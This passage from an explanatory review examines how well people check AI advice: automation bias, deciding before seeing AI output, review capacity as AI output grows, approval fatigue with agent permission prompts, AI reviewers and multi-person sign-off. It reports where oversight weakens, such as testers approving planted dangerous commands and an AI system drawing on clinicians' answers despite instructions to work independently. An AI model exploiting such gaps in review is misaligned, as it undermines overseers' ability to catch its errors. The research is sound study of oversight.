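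Neely notes that this was a laboratory task that tested one diagnostic skill, that 38% of the participants were still in training, and that the system failed much more abruptly than most systems do in practice. A slower decline could be harder to notice, though physicians would also have more time to catch it.

### Forming a view first

If seeing the AI system's answer pulls people towards it, an obvious remedy is to make them decide first. This is one form of "cognitive forcing", which means designing a task so that people have to think before they can accept advice.

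*To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested several forms of cognitive forcing on 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace in order to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI, which was right three times out of four, suggested answers. In some versions, the suggestion and an explanation appeared immediately. In the forcing versions, people had to decide for themselves, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before they saw the suggestion.

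When the advice was wrong, people followed it 64% of the time if it appeared immediately and 48% of the time in the forcing versions. The share who picked the right ingredient rose from 8% to 27%, but people who had no AI got 49% right on the same questions. Over all the questions, forcing made almost no difference (57% against 56%), so people must have lost most of what they gained when the advice was good. Deciding first did no better than the other two forms of forcing, so having to wait half a minute may have been just as useful.

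Agudo and colleagues tested whether it matters if people make a judgment before or after seeing an AI assessment. In their first experiment, 150 people in Spain read witness statements in three criminal cases and judged how likely each defendant was to be guilty. A fictitious AI system also assessed each case, and in the last one its assessment contradicted the evidence. In that case, 66.2% of people who judged before seeing the AI assessment were right, compared with 36.8% of those who had already seen it.

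But then the first group saw the wrong assessment and had to confirm or modify it, and only 43.2% gave the right answer. Among people who saw the AI assessment first, 34.2% did, and the difference was not statistically significant. Deciding first had produced better judgements, but many people then abandoned them. It also made people less accurate when the AI system was right: 35.1% of those who judged first got both of the other cases right, compared with 63.2% of those who had seen the correct assessment.

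In the same experiment, the catch rate depends on what counts as a catch. Only 25 of the 150 participants endorsed the wrong assessment, so the rate is 83% if not endorsing it is enough. It falls to 39% if participants had to give the right answer, which 58 did. The other 67 chose "medium" probability of guilt, apparently because they sensed a problem but hadn't worked out what it was. An executive who responds to a doubtful ranking by asking for a slightly smaller contract is in much the same position.

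In the heart-sound study, physicians who formed a view first did no better overall than those who saw the AI answer first, and they did worse in the final block (52% against 65%). The study divided only 48 physicians between the groups, so some of that gap may be chance, and Neely says the researchers call their results initial evidence. Still, the results are poor for a method that people often propose as the solution.

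Two other medical studies fall in between. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a sample, both before and after receiving AI advice. They switched to the AI's answer in only 67 of 560 assessments, correcting a mistake in 29 and abandoning a right answer in 38. The paper reports an automation bias rate of about 7%, which is those 38 cases as a share of all 560 assessments. Some of the advice was right, so the share of wrong advice that the experts accepted would be higher. Time pressure did not change the 7% rate but seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

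*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested a system that gave mostly good advice to 70 US clinicians working through difficult diagnostic cases. Those who consulted the AI from the start scored 85%. Those who consulted it after writing their own answers scored 82%, up from 75% before they saw its advice. The difference between the two groups was not significant overall, but the clinicians who started with the AI scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps.

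The transcripts also suggest that the AI system's analysis drew on the clinician's answers, even though the researchers had told it to analyse each case independently before considering them. A second opinion of this kind may partly repeat the clinician's own.

On this evidence, deciding before seeing the AI's advice isn't a dependable way to catch more errors. But if the manufacturer's four executives each write down a preferred supplier before opening the AI ranking, and keep their notes away from the AI system, the company at least has a record of their independent views and can see how often they changed their minds after seeing the ranking.

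### Are people and AI better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), the first of two meta-analyses on this question by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences with Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages in standard deviations. People working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.23). In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so this is largely evidence about having a human in the loop.

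The average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI system, the combination did better than either alone (*g* = 0.46). When the AI system was better, the combination did worse than the AI system alone (*g* = −0.54). The meta-analysis describes one set of experiments that used the same design and an equally accurate AI system for different tasks. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI system was right 73% of the time and people 81%, and together they reached 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI system was again right 73% of the time, but people were right only 55%, and together they reached 69%.

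The formula given earlier shows that people must have corrected at least 63% of the AI system's errors to raise accuracy on the birds from 73% to 90%, and more if they also changed any of its right answers to wrong ones. On the hotel reviews, they introduced more errors than they corrected. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI system.

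The update (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*) covers 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. The pattern barely changed, with people using AI doing better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure is based on only 171 results because most experiments didn't test the AI alone. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task. Explanations, which had made no significant difference in 2024, were now associated with larger gains over people working alone.

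AI agents carried out the whole 2026 review, from searching for papers to extracting the numbers, and the researchers checked only a sample of 30 papers at each stage. They also warn that the comparisons between types of task and process are exploratory. Even so, in two largely separate bodies of research, people and AI together have not, on average, done better than the stronger of the two alone, which is awkward for anyone who relies on human approval as a safeguard.

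*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that this conclusion is too pessimistic. It re-analysed the 74 papers behind the first meta-analysis and found that most experiments left out features that help people learn, such as telling them whether their answers were right. Experiments that gave this feedback showed somewhat better combined results, though the evidence for a difference was tentative. If this explanation is correct, it is much more encouraging for radiologists than for company boards, which may wait years to find out whether a decision worked.

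### When checking works

Some reviewers resist bad advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports an experiment in which cadets at the United States Military Academy and members of the public received advice from an AI decision-support system, some of it wrong. Members of the public followed incorrect advice 9.0% of the time, and cadets 3.9%. The experiment does not show which part of the cadets' selection or training explains the difference. It also covered only errors of commission, in which someone follows bad information, and not errors of omission, in which someone misses a problem because the system failed to mention it. Overlooking the manufacturer's bankrupt subcontractor would be an error of omission.

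*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, looked for signs that physicians were adopting a chatbot's assessments as their own. Notes written with and without the chatbot's help were nearly impossible to tell apart. This suggests that physicians didn't copy the chatbot, but it doesn't show that they checked its assessments.

The most useful success for strategic decisions may come from social science, because it involved long, open-ended analyses instead of quick yes-or-no judgements. In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026) had AI agents carry out complete research projects on four datasets. In one arrangement, the agents worked through every stage without stopping. In the other, a person had to approve the research question, then the method for establishing cause and effect, and finally publication,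 while fixed code handled the data and calculations. Independent experts found critical failures in 72% of the unrestricted projects and 16% of the restricted ones. The gap was widest (88% against 16%) for population registers from Qing-dynasty China, an obscure dataset that the underlying model had probably seen little of in training.

The comparison changed the human approvals and the fixed code at the same time, but a follow-up with 80 projects suggested that each contributed independently. Zhu and colleagues did not record what the approvers did, such as how long they spent or how often they disagreed. Of the restricted projects, 35% still lacked a credible method. The timing of the approvals is still instructive, because people committed to a question and a method before they could see the results, when nobody yet had an attractive answer to defend. The manufacturer's executives could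 similarly approve the selection criteria before the AI system ranks anyone.

Compulsory approvals are not enough on their own. Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026), in *Usable Is Not Enough*, surveyed 63 people who had just tried an AI system for reviewing research literature that required them to confirm each stage. Even so, 35% reported high trust in its summaries without further human checking. The survey did not measure how many errors they would have missed.

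### Executives, consultants and strategy

Few experiments have tested managers on anything like a strategic decision. In one that *Harvard Business Review* published in 2025, more than 300 managers and executives looked at a recent chart of Nvidia's share price and predicted where it would go. Some consulted ChatGPT and others talked to their peers. Çelebi (2025) reports in *AI made executives worse at stock picking* that the ChatGPT users became more optimistic and more overconfident than those who talked to peers, and that their forecasts were less accurate.

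The direction of the effect fits what is known about the tool. *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2025) found that language models' forecasts extrapolate too much from recent returns, are too optimistic, and have ranges that are too narrow. A user who adopted the model's forecast would also adopt these faults, whereas a group of colleagues might include someone who thinks the price has already risen too far.

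However, the experiment is weak evidence about executives' judgement in general. Everyone forecast the price of the same share, Nvidia, so the accuracy result depends on a single outcome. If the price had soared, the optimists would have looked right. The finding about overconfidence is stronger, but the comparison with peer discussion doesn't show how much ChatGPT increased overconfidence and how much colleagues reduced it. Participants also had no error to catch at the time, since nobody knew what the price would be.

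Experiments with consultants come closer to testing whether people check AI advice. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises a 2023 study by Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which consultants used generative AI on several kinds of work. They completed 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster when the tasks were within the AI system's abilities. On a task chosen to lie just outside those abilities, they were 19 percentage points less likely to be correct than consultants working without AI. Boston Consulting Group (BCG), which ran the experiment with academics from several business schools, says that the tool's persuasiveness made it hard for consultants to tell the two kinds of task apart.

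According to McGlauflin (2023) in *Fortune*, some participants had 30 minutes of training on ChatGPT, including its limitations, but their results on the business problem fell further than those of people without training, apparently because the session made them overconfident. The AI system dates from 2023, and current models can probably solve that problem. But people will still have trouble telling which problems a model can't solve as models improve, and this may get harder if failures become rarer and better written.

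The academic journal *Strategy Science* published a special issue on AI and strategy in 2026. Its introductory essay, *Can AI Do Strategy?*, describes two tests with contrasting results. In one, Kumar and colleagues used machine learning to predict how the stock market would react to acquisitions, and found that models trained on a long history of deals could outperform human decision makers. On this narrow task, an executive who overrode the model would often make the prediction worse.

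Kanis and colleagues studied how people picture a strategic problem when they are short of time or have access to a language model. With the model, people considered a wider range of factors but thought about each in less depth, and their strategic foresight did not improve. The essay says that the extra material risks overloading people and weakening their sense that the decision is theirs. This would be a problem for an approver even if everything the model wrote were true, because a longer list of considerations doesn't show which ones matter.

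### From known answers to strategic decisions

Researchers could measure the catch rates reported here because they knew the right answers, such as which mammograms the system had misread and which ingredient contained the most carbohydrate. There is no known right answer for the supplier move as a whole, but the executives can still check the factual claims behind it, such as the price quotations and the new plant's capacity. The experiments are a reasonable guide to how well executives would check these claims, and suggest that they would miss a substantial share of the errors, particularly if checking took extra effort.

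Other parts of the decision are forecasts, such as whether demand will stay above 80,000 units. An approver can ask what a forecast assumes and how accurate earlier ones were, but can't know at the time of approval whether it is wrong. Some parts are matters of judgement, such as how much extra to pay for a more resilient supply. If the head of operations rejects the AI ranking because it gives too little weight to resilience, they have overridden the AI, but the question of whether they caught an error doesn't apply.

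*Can AI Do Strategy?* ranks strategic questions by how far they go beyond existing data. At the lowest level, a company asks what will happen if a trend continues. At the next level, it asks what a familiar action would cause, and above that, what would happen if it tried something that has worked only elsewhere. At the top, it invents a new business model, and evidence to test the idea doesn't exist until the company has paid to launch it. Kumar and colleagues' acquisition study belongs to the lowest level. The higher the level of a decision, the less we can infer from the experiments about the value of human review or of the AI advice.

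Experiments may also underestimate how well people catch errors. Participants usually had a few minutes per case and nobody to ask, whereas the manufacturer's executives have weeks, a finance department, and the option of visiting the plant. The executives also know their industry, and in the meta-analysis people added most where they were better than the AI system. On the other hand, experimenters put the relevant evidence on the screen, while a board may receive a one-page summary that omits the decisive fact. Experiments also often contain errors in a quarter or more of the cases, which gave participants repeated chances to become suspicious, while an executive may approve only one such proposal in five years.

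Researchers can test foresight directly by choosing decisions with quick results. Michigan Ross, the University of Michigan's business school, describes a tournament in which language models, 346 managers and three investors predicted which of 30 live crowdfunding projects would raise the most money. The projects had launched after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have seen the results. The same format could test whether managers catch a model's errors, if they saw its ranking and researchers counted how many of their changes improved it. This would be harder to do for decisions such as supplier contracts, which take longer to play out than the weeks a crowdfunding campaign lasts.

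Companies can test how well their own reviewers catch errors in the parts of AI advice that have right answers. Neely recommends planting known errors among the outputs, counting how many the reviewers catch, and setting thresholds at which the machine has to defer. The manufacturer could do this with practice papers based on past purchases, so that no planted error ends up in a real contract. It might change a currency, use an expired quotation, or delete the sentence about the subcontractor. If the executives caught 10 of 20 planted errors, their estimated catch rate would be 50%, but with so few trials the true rate could plausibly be about 30% to 70%. The company should also include papers without errors, because otherwise an executive could get a perfect score by rejecting every paper.

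## What happens to human review as AI output grows?

The share of errors that reviewers catch in practice papers applies to real papers only if they have as much time to check each one. AI often speeds up writing more than checking, so reviewers can end up with less time per document even if nobody decides to be less careful.

Suppose five reviewers each spend six hours a day checking AI outputs. Together they have 1,800 minutes, enough to spend 20 minutes on each of 90 items. If the number of items rises to 360, each gets 5 minutes, unless the team leaves some unread or lets a backlog build up.

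The damage depends on how quickly people find errors. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, borrows a formula from search theory for the chance of finding an error within *t* minutes:

1 − *e*^(−*t*/*k*)

Here *k* is the average time it takes to find an existing error, and *e* is about 2.718. If *k* is 5 minutes, Lijo's illustrative figure, and one item in ten contains an error, reviewers who spend 20 minutes per item miss about 2% of the day's 9 errors, or one error every six days. With 5 minutes per item, they miss 37% of 36 errors, or about 13 a day. Quadrupling output this way increases missed errors about eightyfold.

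The team would miss even more errors, about 27 a day, if it spent 20 minutes on each of 90 of the 360 items and approved the rest unread. But the formula assumes that reviewers can start finding errors in the first minute. If they need ten minutes to understand an item, they will catch nothing in five, and the team would catch more errors by reading fewer items properly.

### Does review have to fall behind?

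Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, states the limit as an inequality. Let *V* be the number of items, *L* the reviewer time each one needs, and *C* the reviewer time available. Proper review is possible only if:

*V* × *L* ≤ *C*

Naito argues that review becomes nominal once the load stays above reviewers' capacity, provided three conditions hold. The first is that people or organisations remain accountable for errors, so they can't discharge their duty to review by pointing to the AI system. The second is that capacity grows slowly. The third is that anyone can submit work, so the number of submissions isn't tied to what reviewers can handle.

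If the review load grows by a fixed percentage each year and capacity by a fixed amount, the load will eventually overtake capacity. If the load grows by 30% a year and capacity otherwise stays the same, doubling the number of reviewers delays that point by only 2.6 years (ln 2 / ln 1.3), and even permanently cutting the load by 95% delays it by only 11.4 years. Slowing the growth helps more, since halving a moderate growth rate roughly doubles the time left. Naito therefore prefers to limit what enters review rather than rely on recruitment alone.

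The mathematics is sound, but Naito calls the inequality an uncalibrated hypothesis, and the conditions do not hold everywhere. Patent offices fit the open-submission condition well. The Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times the previous month's total, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. Naito excludes hospitals whose fixed staff diagnose a caseload they control. The manufacturer falls in between because it decides how many factory moves to consider but can't as easily stop its staff from attaching another AI-written report to each proposal.

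Patent examination also provides evidence that review gets worse when reviewers have less time for each item. Naito cites research on examiners whose promotions reduced the hours they could spend on each application. After promotion, they searched less for prior art and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

Review capacity can also grow, partly through AI. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports an audit of 188 Californian debt cases in which a court had already entered judgment, 32% of which contained defects requiring amendment. In a simulated review, an AI assistant that cited the case files raised reviewers' accuracy by 6.0% and cut their time by more than 25%. A 25% saving would cut the five reviewers' time per item from 20 minutes to 15, so they could handle 120 items instead of 90. That is still well short of 360 and would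 cover only about a year of 30% growth, so reviewers would need repeated improvements of this size to keep up.

A more accurate AI system doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. In Naito's example, AI triples the number of applications an agency receives, so harmful approvals rise by half even though better screening halves the agency's error rate.

### A company that doubled its output

The most detailed field evidence comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which tracked 802 developers and 196,212 code changes at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of code changes each engineer merged per month. The company approached this target only in the tenth month. By then, the total number of changes had grown by a factor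 of 3.1 but the number of reviewers by a factor of only 1.5, so each reviewer's load had roughly doubled.

| Share of code changes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Reviewed by an automated AI reviewer | about 19% | about 84% |

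The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three changes a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. This is consistent with reviewers having a fixed amount of careful attention, although someone can read a change closely and have no comments.

Yet the code did not get obviously worse. The share of changes that undid earlier ones fell slightly. In the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix in the same project than a new feature. After adjustment for author, month and size, AI-written changes took about 20% longer than other changes to go from first human review to merging, so reviewers weren't simply approving them.

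This counts against the idea that quality promptly collapses when people review less. If people had been catching many serious faults that the automated reviewers missed, reverts should have risen. They may not have risen because the automated reviewers caught most of what people used to catch, because the code had improved, or because human review had never stopped many faults of this kind. The study can't distinguish between these explanations.

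A revert rate also misses many problems, because a fault counts only if somebody notices it, traces it to a particular change and undoes that change instead of patching it. A security hole that nobody has exploited doesn't count, nor does code that works but that no employee understands. A stable revert rate can also hide a growing number of reverts. Reverts per developer rose 1.4 times, though more slowly than code changes as a whole (1.8 times). He et al. conclude only that they found no evidence of a sudden drop in quality.

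In public software projects, the depth of review may have fallen more than the share of changes reviewed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of the changes with no trace of AI throughout the period, and the share was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for AI-assisted changes. But by June 2026, comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 rate for AI-assisted changes and to 46% for the others. Longer or cleaner changes would also lower this rate. If reviewers were paying less attention, the decline had spread to work that people wrote themselves.

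### What people do instead of reading everything

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers about how they supervise AI agents that write software. The developers did much of their supervision before the agent started, by listing things it must not delete, splitting large jobs into small ones and agreeing a plan with it. They rarely watched it work and spent most of their remaining effort reviewing the result.

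Reading all the code was slow because the developers hadn't written it, and they had to reread it after each correction in case other parts had changed. To save time, some assumed that the agent had followed the agreed plan, or that the code was right if it passed the tests. Others skimmed the agent's output and its summary for anything odd. When the subject was unfamiliar, they tended to trust the agent, and one developer was more confident when two agents gave similar answers.

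Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. Developers did vary their effort with the stakes. One read and approved every line of serious software, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. But a plan doesn't show whether the agent followed it. The manufacturer's executives could approve sensible selection criteria and then wrongly assume that the AI system had applied them.

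Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, the researchers' employer, and most of the tasks were so small that live monitoring seemed unnecessary. Tasks may not stay that small. Digital Watch reports that the most autonomous sessions with Anthropic's Claude Code already ran for more than forty minutes.

### Approving one command after another

Claude Code can ask for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the high approval rate alone doesn't show that people are careless. The same reasoning applies to a low override rate.

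Anthropic tested whether people would notice a dangerous command. It hired 1,053 professional testers and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous one. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when it came early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers stopped six that the automated check would have allowed, so using both would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

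Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the automated check the default, and it has a commercial interest in agents that run with fewer interruptions. The testers worked in an artificial environment and had nothing of their own to lose, so developers protecting their own systems might be more careful. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

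By contrast, the same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code showed them for whole tasks. Many may have wanted something different without having found an error. Even so, people evidently engage more with a proposal that gives them something substantial to disagree with than with the fiftieth request to run a command. An executive reviewing one large proposal is better placed than the testers, unless it is split into many small approvals.

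### Deciding what people need to see

If people can't check everything, the organisation has to decide what they will check. Random sampling is the simplest method. It gives a fair estimate of how often the AI system is wrong, but it doesn't catch errors in the outputs nobody reads. Showing that a system rarely errs also takes many samples. Lijo calculates that a reviewer would have to find 352 error-free drafts in a row to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.85%.

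Another method has people review only the outputs that the system rates as low-confidence. Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, tested it on six kinds of document work from financial services, aiming to leave errors in no more than 1% of the output. When the tool gave no confidence rating, reviewers had to check everything because they had no basis for skipping any of it. When the tool cited its sources and stated its confidence, they had to check only 49%, and errors stayed within the limit in 17 of 20 setups. Having the tool check its own work reduced the share to 44%, but errors stayed within the limit in only 16 setups and the work took nearly twice as long.

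These averages include the method's weakest result, which came when the tools summarised real company filings. There, the tools' stated confidence was almost useless for telling right claims from wrong ones, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. This is a problem for anyone preparing board papers, because filings are the kind of document that executives are most likely to receive.

The share of outputs sent to people can also depend on technical details that executives are unlikely to ask about. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had eight setups of one AI model sort 1,200 questions to the British prime minister by policy topic. Their accuracy ranged only from 68.2% to 70.3%, but a rule that sent every output scoring below 0.99 to a person would have sent 0.9% of them under one setup and 41.0% under another. A company could therefore announce that people review all doubtful cases when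 they review less than 1% of outputs.

### Can AI reviewers take over?

Developers already use AI to review code as well as to write it. In the survey in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 13% to 23% of respondents, depending on the use, had AI generate review comments autonomously. Interviews suggested that people may have started doing this because the number of code changes was growing.

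One AI reviewer can add a good deal to human review. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours judging individual criticisms in human and AI reviews of 82 scientific papers. An AI reviewer raised 27.1% of the points that a given human reviewer had made, about as many as a second human did (25.8%). Roughly a quarter of the AI criticisms were unlike any the human reviewers made. Adding more AI reviewers helps less because they repeat each other. Pairs of AI reviewers overlapped by 21.0%, compared with 3.1% for pairs of humans.

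Agreement between AI systems is therefore weak evidence that they are right. On 191 questions in Yorke's experiment, all eight setups gave the same answer and the human coders gave a different one. Keeping only the questions on which all the setups agreed raised measured accuracy to 79.0%, so about a fifth of the unanimous answers didn't match the human coding. Those setups shared one model, and disagreements between different models might be more useful. But if the manufacturer asks the same system to write the supplier ranking and then review it, a review that finds no problems adds little evidence that the ranking is right.

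How much an AI reviewer checks can also depend on the error rate it is told to expect. In October 2026, Lijo reported an experiment in which an AI reviewer checked figures in AI-written financial briefs against company filings. When told the true error rate, it checked more as the rate rose, although it tended to switch abruptly between checking everything and checking nothing. When told that errors were ten times rarer than they were, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it was told the true rate.

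The experiment used one model with explicit instructions about costs, so it provides no direct evidence about people. But companies that rely on AI reviewers have reason to control what those reviewers are told about the drafting system, because telling a reviewer that the system is highly reliable may be enough to stop it checking.

### Review debt

Checking skipped at one stage is left for a later one. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) describes how, when researchers don't verify AI-assisted work, the burden passes to the journal's reviewers, who can't realistically reconstruct every analysis. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) makes a similar point about software and suggests that contributors should supply evidence that they understand and have tested what they submit. At the manufacturer, an analyst would similarly state which of the AI system's sources they had opened and which they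 hadn't.

Rosenbacke and colleagues apply the idea to the companies building the most advanced AI. They say a company has "review debt" when it trains or releases a new generation of systems before adequately assessing the important problems and uncertainties found in the last one. To give warning of this, they propose publishing how long each generation took to build, from the start of training until it was ready for release, and how long an independent team with full access took to complete a review whose contents were fixed in advance.

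A widening gap would suggest that checking is falling behind. But Rosenbacke and colleagues say the comparison doesn't measure safety, since the length of a review doesn't show how good it is. Checking also need not take less time than building. Companies could manipulate the figures by starting the building clock late or defining the review narrowly. The proposal therefore includes a rule, published beforehand, on what reviewers must finish before the next major step. Ideally, an outside supervisor would keep both clocks.

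A company using AI could adopt a small version of this. Suppose the manufacturer's system ranks suppliers in two hours, but verifying the new plant's capacity takes three weeks. The difference becomes a concern if the company gives its old supplier notice in the second week. A rule against giving notice before the verification is complete would prevent that.

### Few decisions, many documents

The capacity limit can affect strategic decisions even though they don't arrive 360 at a time. The proposal for a single factory move can now rest on dozens of AI-made market reports, cost models and supplier profiles, so *L* in Naito's inequality grows while *V* stays at one.

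*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that a group of AI agents had produced 53 pieces of research that still needed checking. If each took three working days to check, one person would need about 160 working days, or more than seven months. The estimate is rough and concerns scientific work, where the checker must also judge novelty, but executives with a month to decide could not check nearly that much material themselves.

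High stakes also justify more checking of each document. In Lijo's model, the most worthwhile checking time, when it is above zero, is:

*k* × ln(*q* × (*c* − *r*) / *k*)

Here *q* is the share of drafts with an error, *c* is the number of minutes lost if an error is missed, and *r* is the number of minutes needed to repair one. If an error takes 5 minutes to find on average (*k*) and 10 minutes to repair, and 5% of drafts contain one, then a missed error that would lose ten hours justifies about 9 minutes of checking. If it would lose the manufacturer 6,000 hours, about 41 minutes of checking is justified. A real supplier report would take longer to check, because finding an error in it probably takes more than five minutes on average.

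The executives can save time by checking only the few facts that could change their choice of supplier, since most errors in the 53 reports would not affect it. These facts include whether the new plant can meet demand and whether its subcontractor is solvent, and someone could check each one against original records or by visiting the plant. This works only if the executives know which facts matter. If they ask the AI system to list them, they are relying on it not to omit an important one, such as the subcontractor's solvency.

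## What changes when several people must approve?

The manufacturer's four executives could divide the important facts among themselves or all check the same ones. How much the extra approvals help depends on how independently the approvers work and how much each relies on the others. Under some arrangements, they catch fewer errors together than one careful person would alone, even though four approvals look safer than one.

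### The arithmetic of extra approvals

One reviewer who catches 60% of errors misses 40%. Suppose there are three reviewers whose misses are statistically independent. If each catches 60% of errors, all three miss about 6% (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). But if each relaxes because two colleagues are also checking, and catches only 25%, all three miss about 42% (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75).

If *n* reviewers work independently and each catches a fraction *c* of the errors, together they miss (1 − *c*)^*n* of them. One careful reviewer who catches 60% misses 40%, while three who relax a little and catch 45% each miss only 17%. The three do worse than the one only if their catch rates fall below about 26%. Reviewers would therefore have to become much less careful for that alone to cancel the benefit, but they can also miss the same errors or leave parts of the decision unchecked.

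| Arrangement | Share of errors missed |
|---|---|
| One reviewer who catches 60% | 40% |
| Three independent reviewers who each catch 60% | 6% |
| Three independent reviewers who each catch 45% | 17% |
| Three independent reviewers who each catch 25% | 42% |
| Three careful reviewers whose shared summary hides 30% of errors | 34% |
| Three reviewers who each check a different third | 40% |
| The same, with a fifth of errors in nobody's part | 52% |

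When an AI system writes the paper that everyone reads, the most likely problem is the shared summary. If it leaves out the evidence of 30% of the errors, no one who relies on it can catch those errors, however many people sign. Three careful reviewers would find nearly all the rest, but would still miss about 34% of errors overall. The manufacturer's paper omitted the subcontractor's finances. A fifth person signing the same paper wouldn't discover them, but an executive who opened the original evidence might.

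Dividing the work creates a different problem. If finance checks the prices, operations the plant and legal affairs the contract, only one reviewer checks for each error, so the group misses 40% of them. Specialists may do better than that on their own subjects, and each has more time for a smaller part. But some errors span departments. The 80,000-unit threshold combines a sales forecast with the new plant's costs, so finance and operations could each assume the other was checking it.

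*AI and the Diffusion of Responsibility*, a Canadian legal column in Slaw, describes responsibility becoming diffused when organizations approve the AI tools themselves. When asked who was responsible for the risks, managers and lawyers often answered "We have a committee" or "IT says it's fine". The IT department had usually assessed security and compatibility, but those checks don't establish whether staff can rely on what the tool writes. The column reports impressions from conversations, so it can't show how common the problem is.

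Extra approvers also reject more good proposals. Suppose each of the three careful reviewers wrongly rejects 5% of sound recommendations, and one rejection is enough to stop a proposal. If they work independently, together they would reject 14% of sound recommendations. If the AI system is right 90% of the time, one such reviewer raises the share of right decisions to 91.5%, but three lower it to 86.5%, which is worse than having no review. This calculation again assumes that all mistakes are equally harmful and every rejection is final. The loss of accuracy is much smaller if an objection only makes the group reconsider.

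### Two people watching one machine

"Social loafing" is people's tendency to put less effort into a task when they share it. *Monitoring and cross-checking automation*, by Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, tested for it in 36 people running a simulated chemical plant. One of their three jobs was to cross-check a highly reliable automated process. Participants who believed a crewmate was also checking it made significantly fewer checks than those who worked alone. Even the combined number of checks by both crew members didn't differ significantly from one person's. With so few participants, though, the experiment could have missed a modest team advantage.

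Two larger experiments in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) measured the automation failures people found as well as the checks they made. People who shared the monitoring and expected the researchers to evaluate only the team's result found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. As a result, pairs did no better than individuals. People who shared the monitoring but expected feedback on their own performance checked about as carefully as people working alone, and their pairs did better than individuals.

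A 25% drop doesn't always cancel the benefit of a second person. If people catch 60% of failures alone and 45% when sharing, two independent people still catch about 70%. If they catch 89% alone, the same drop leaves each catching about 67% and the pair about 89%, no better than one person working alone. Loafing therefore reduces the benefit of a second check most when individuals are already good at the task.

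The manufacturer's executives sign one after another, which is closer to the setup in a later pair of experiments. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, had people search simulated mammograms for the letter E, which appeared in a tenth of the images. Some worked alone, and others believed they were the first or second inspector in a pair. When second inspectors couldn't see what the first had marked, neither first nor second inspectors reduced their effort. People working alone found 39.8% of the targets, while pairs found 70.9%, slightly more than the 64% or so expected from two people working independently at the solo rate. Pairs also raised more false alarms, 3.0 per session compared with 1.6 for people working alone.

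In the other experiment, second inspectors saw marks that seemed to come from their partner but came from a script. The script marked the targets correctly for the first three-quarters of the session and then marked none. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors. But when the marks stopped, they found about as many targets as people working alone, and pairs together found 67%. Sharing the first person's findings changed how people worked, but the second check was still useful. Each group had only about 20 people, and Cymek formed the pairs afterwards by combining the results of people who had worked on unconnected computers.

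Second checkers reduced their effort more in some earlier experiments that Cymek reviews. In one, people who were doing several tasks at once and could see a reliable colleague's verdicts checked much less and found fewer defects than people working alone, although pairs together still did better than individuals. In another, people looking for errors in a document spent less time and missed more if a highly reliable person had already reviewed it, but not if the first reviewer was less reliable. A busy head of finance who receives a paper already signed by a respected colleague is in a similar position.

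### Double-checking medicines

Hospitals have long required two nurses to check certain medicines before giving them. *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020) reports on observations of 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. The rules required a double check for 3,563 of these doses. Nurses completed one for 93.5% of them, but only 1% of the required checks were independent. In another 92.5%, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second, which the researchers call a "primed" check.

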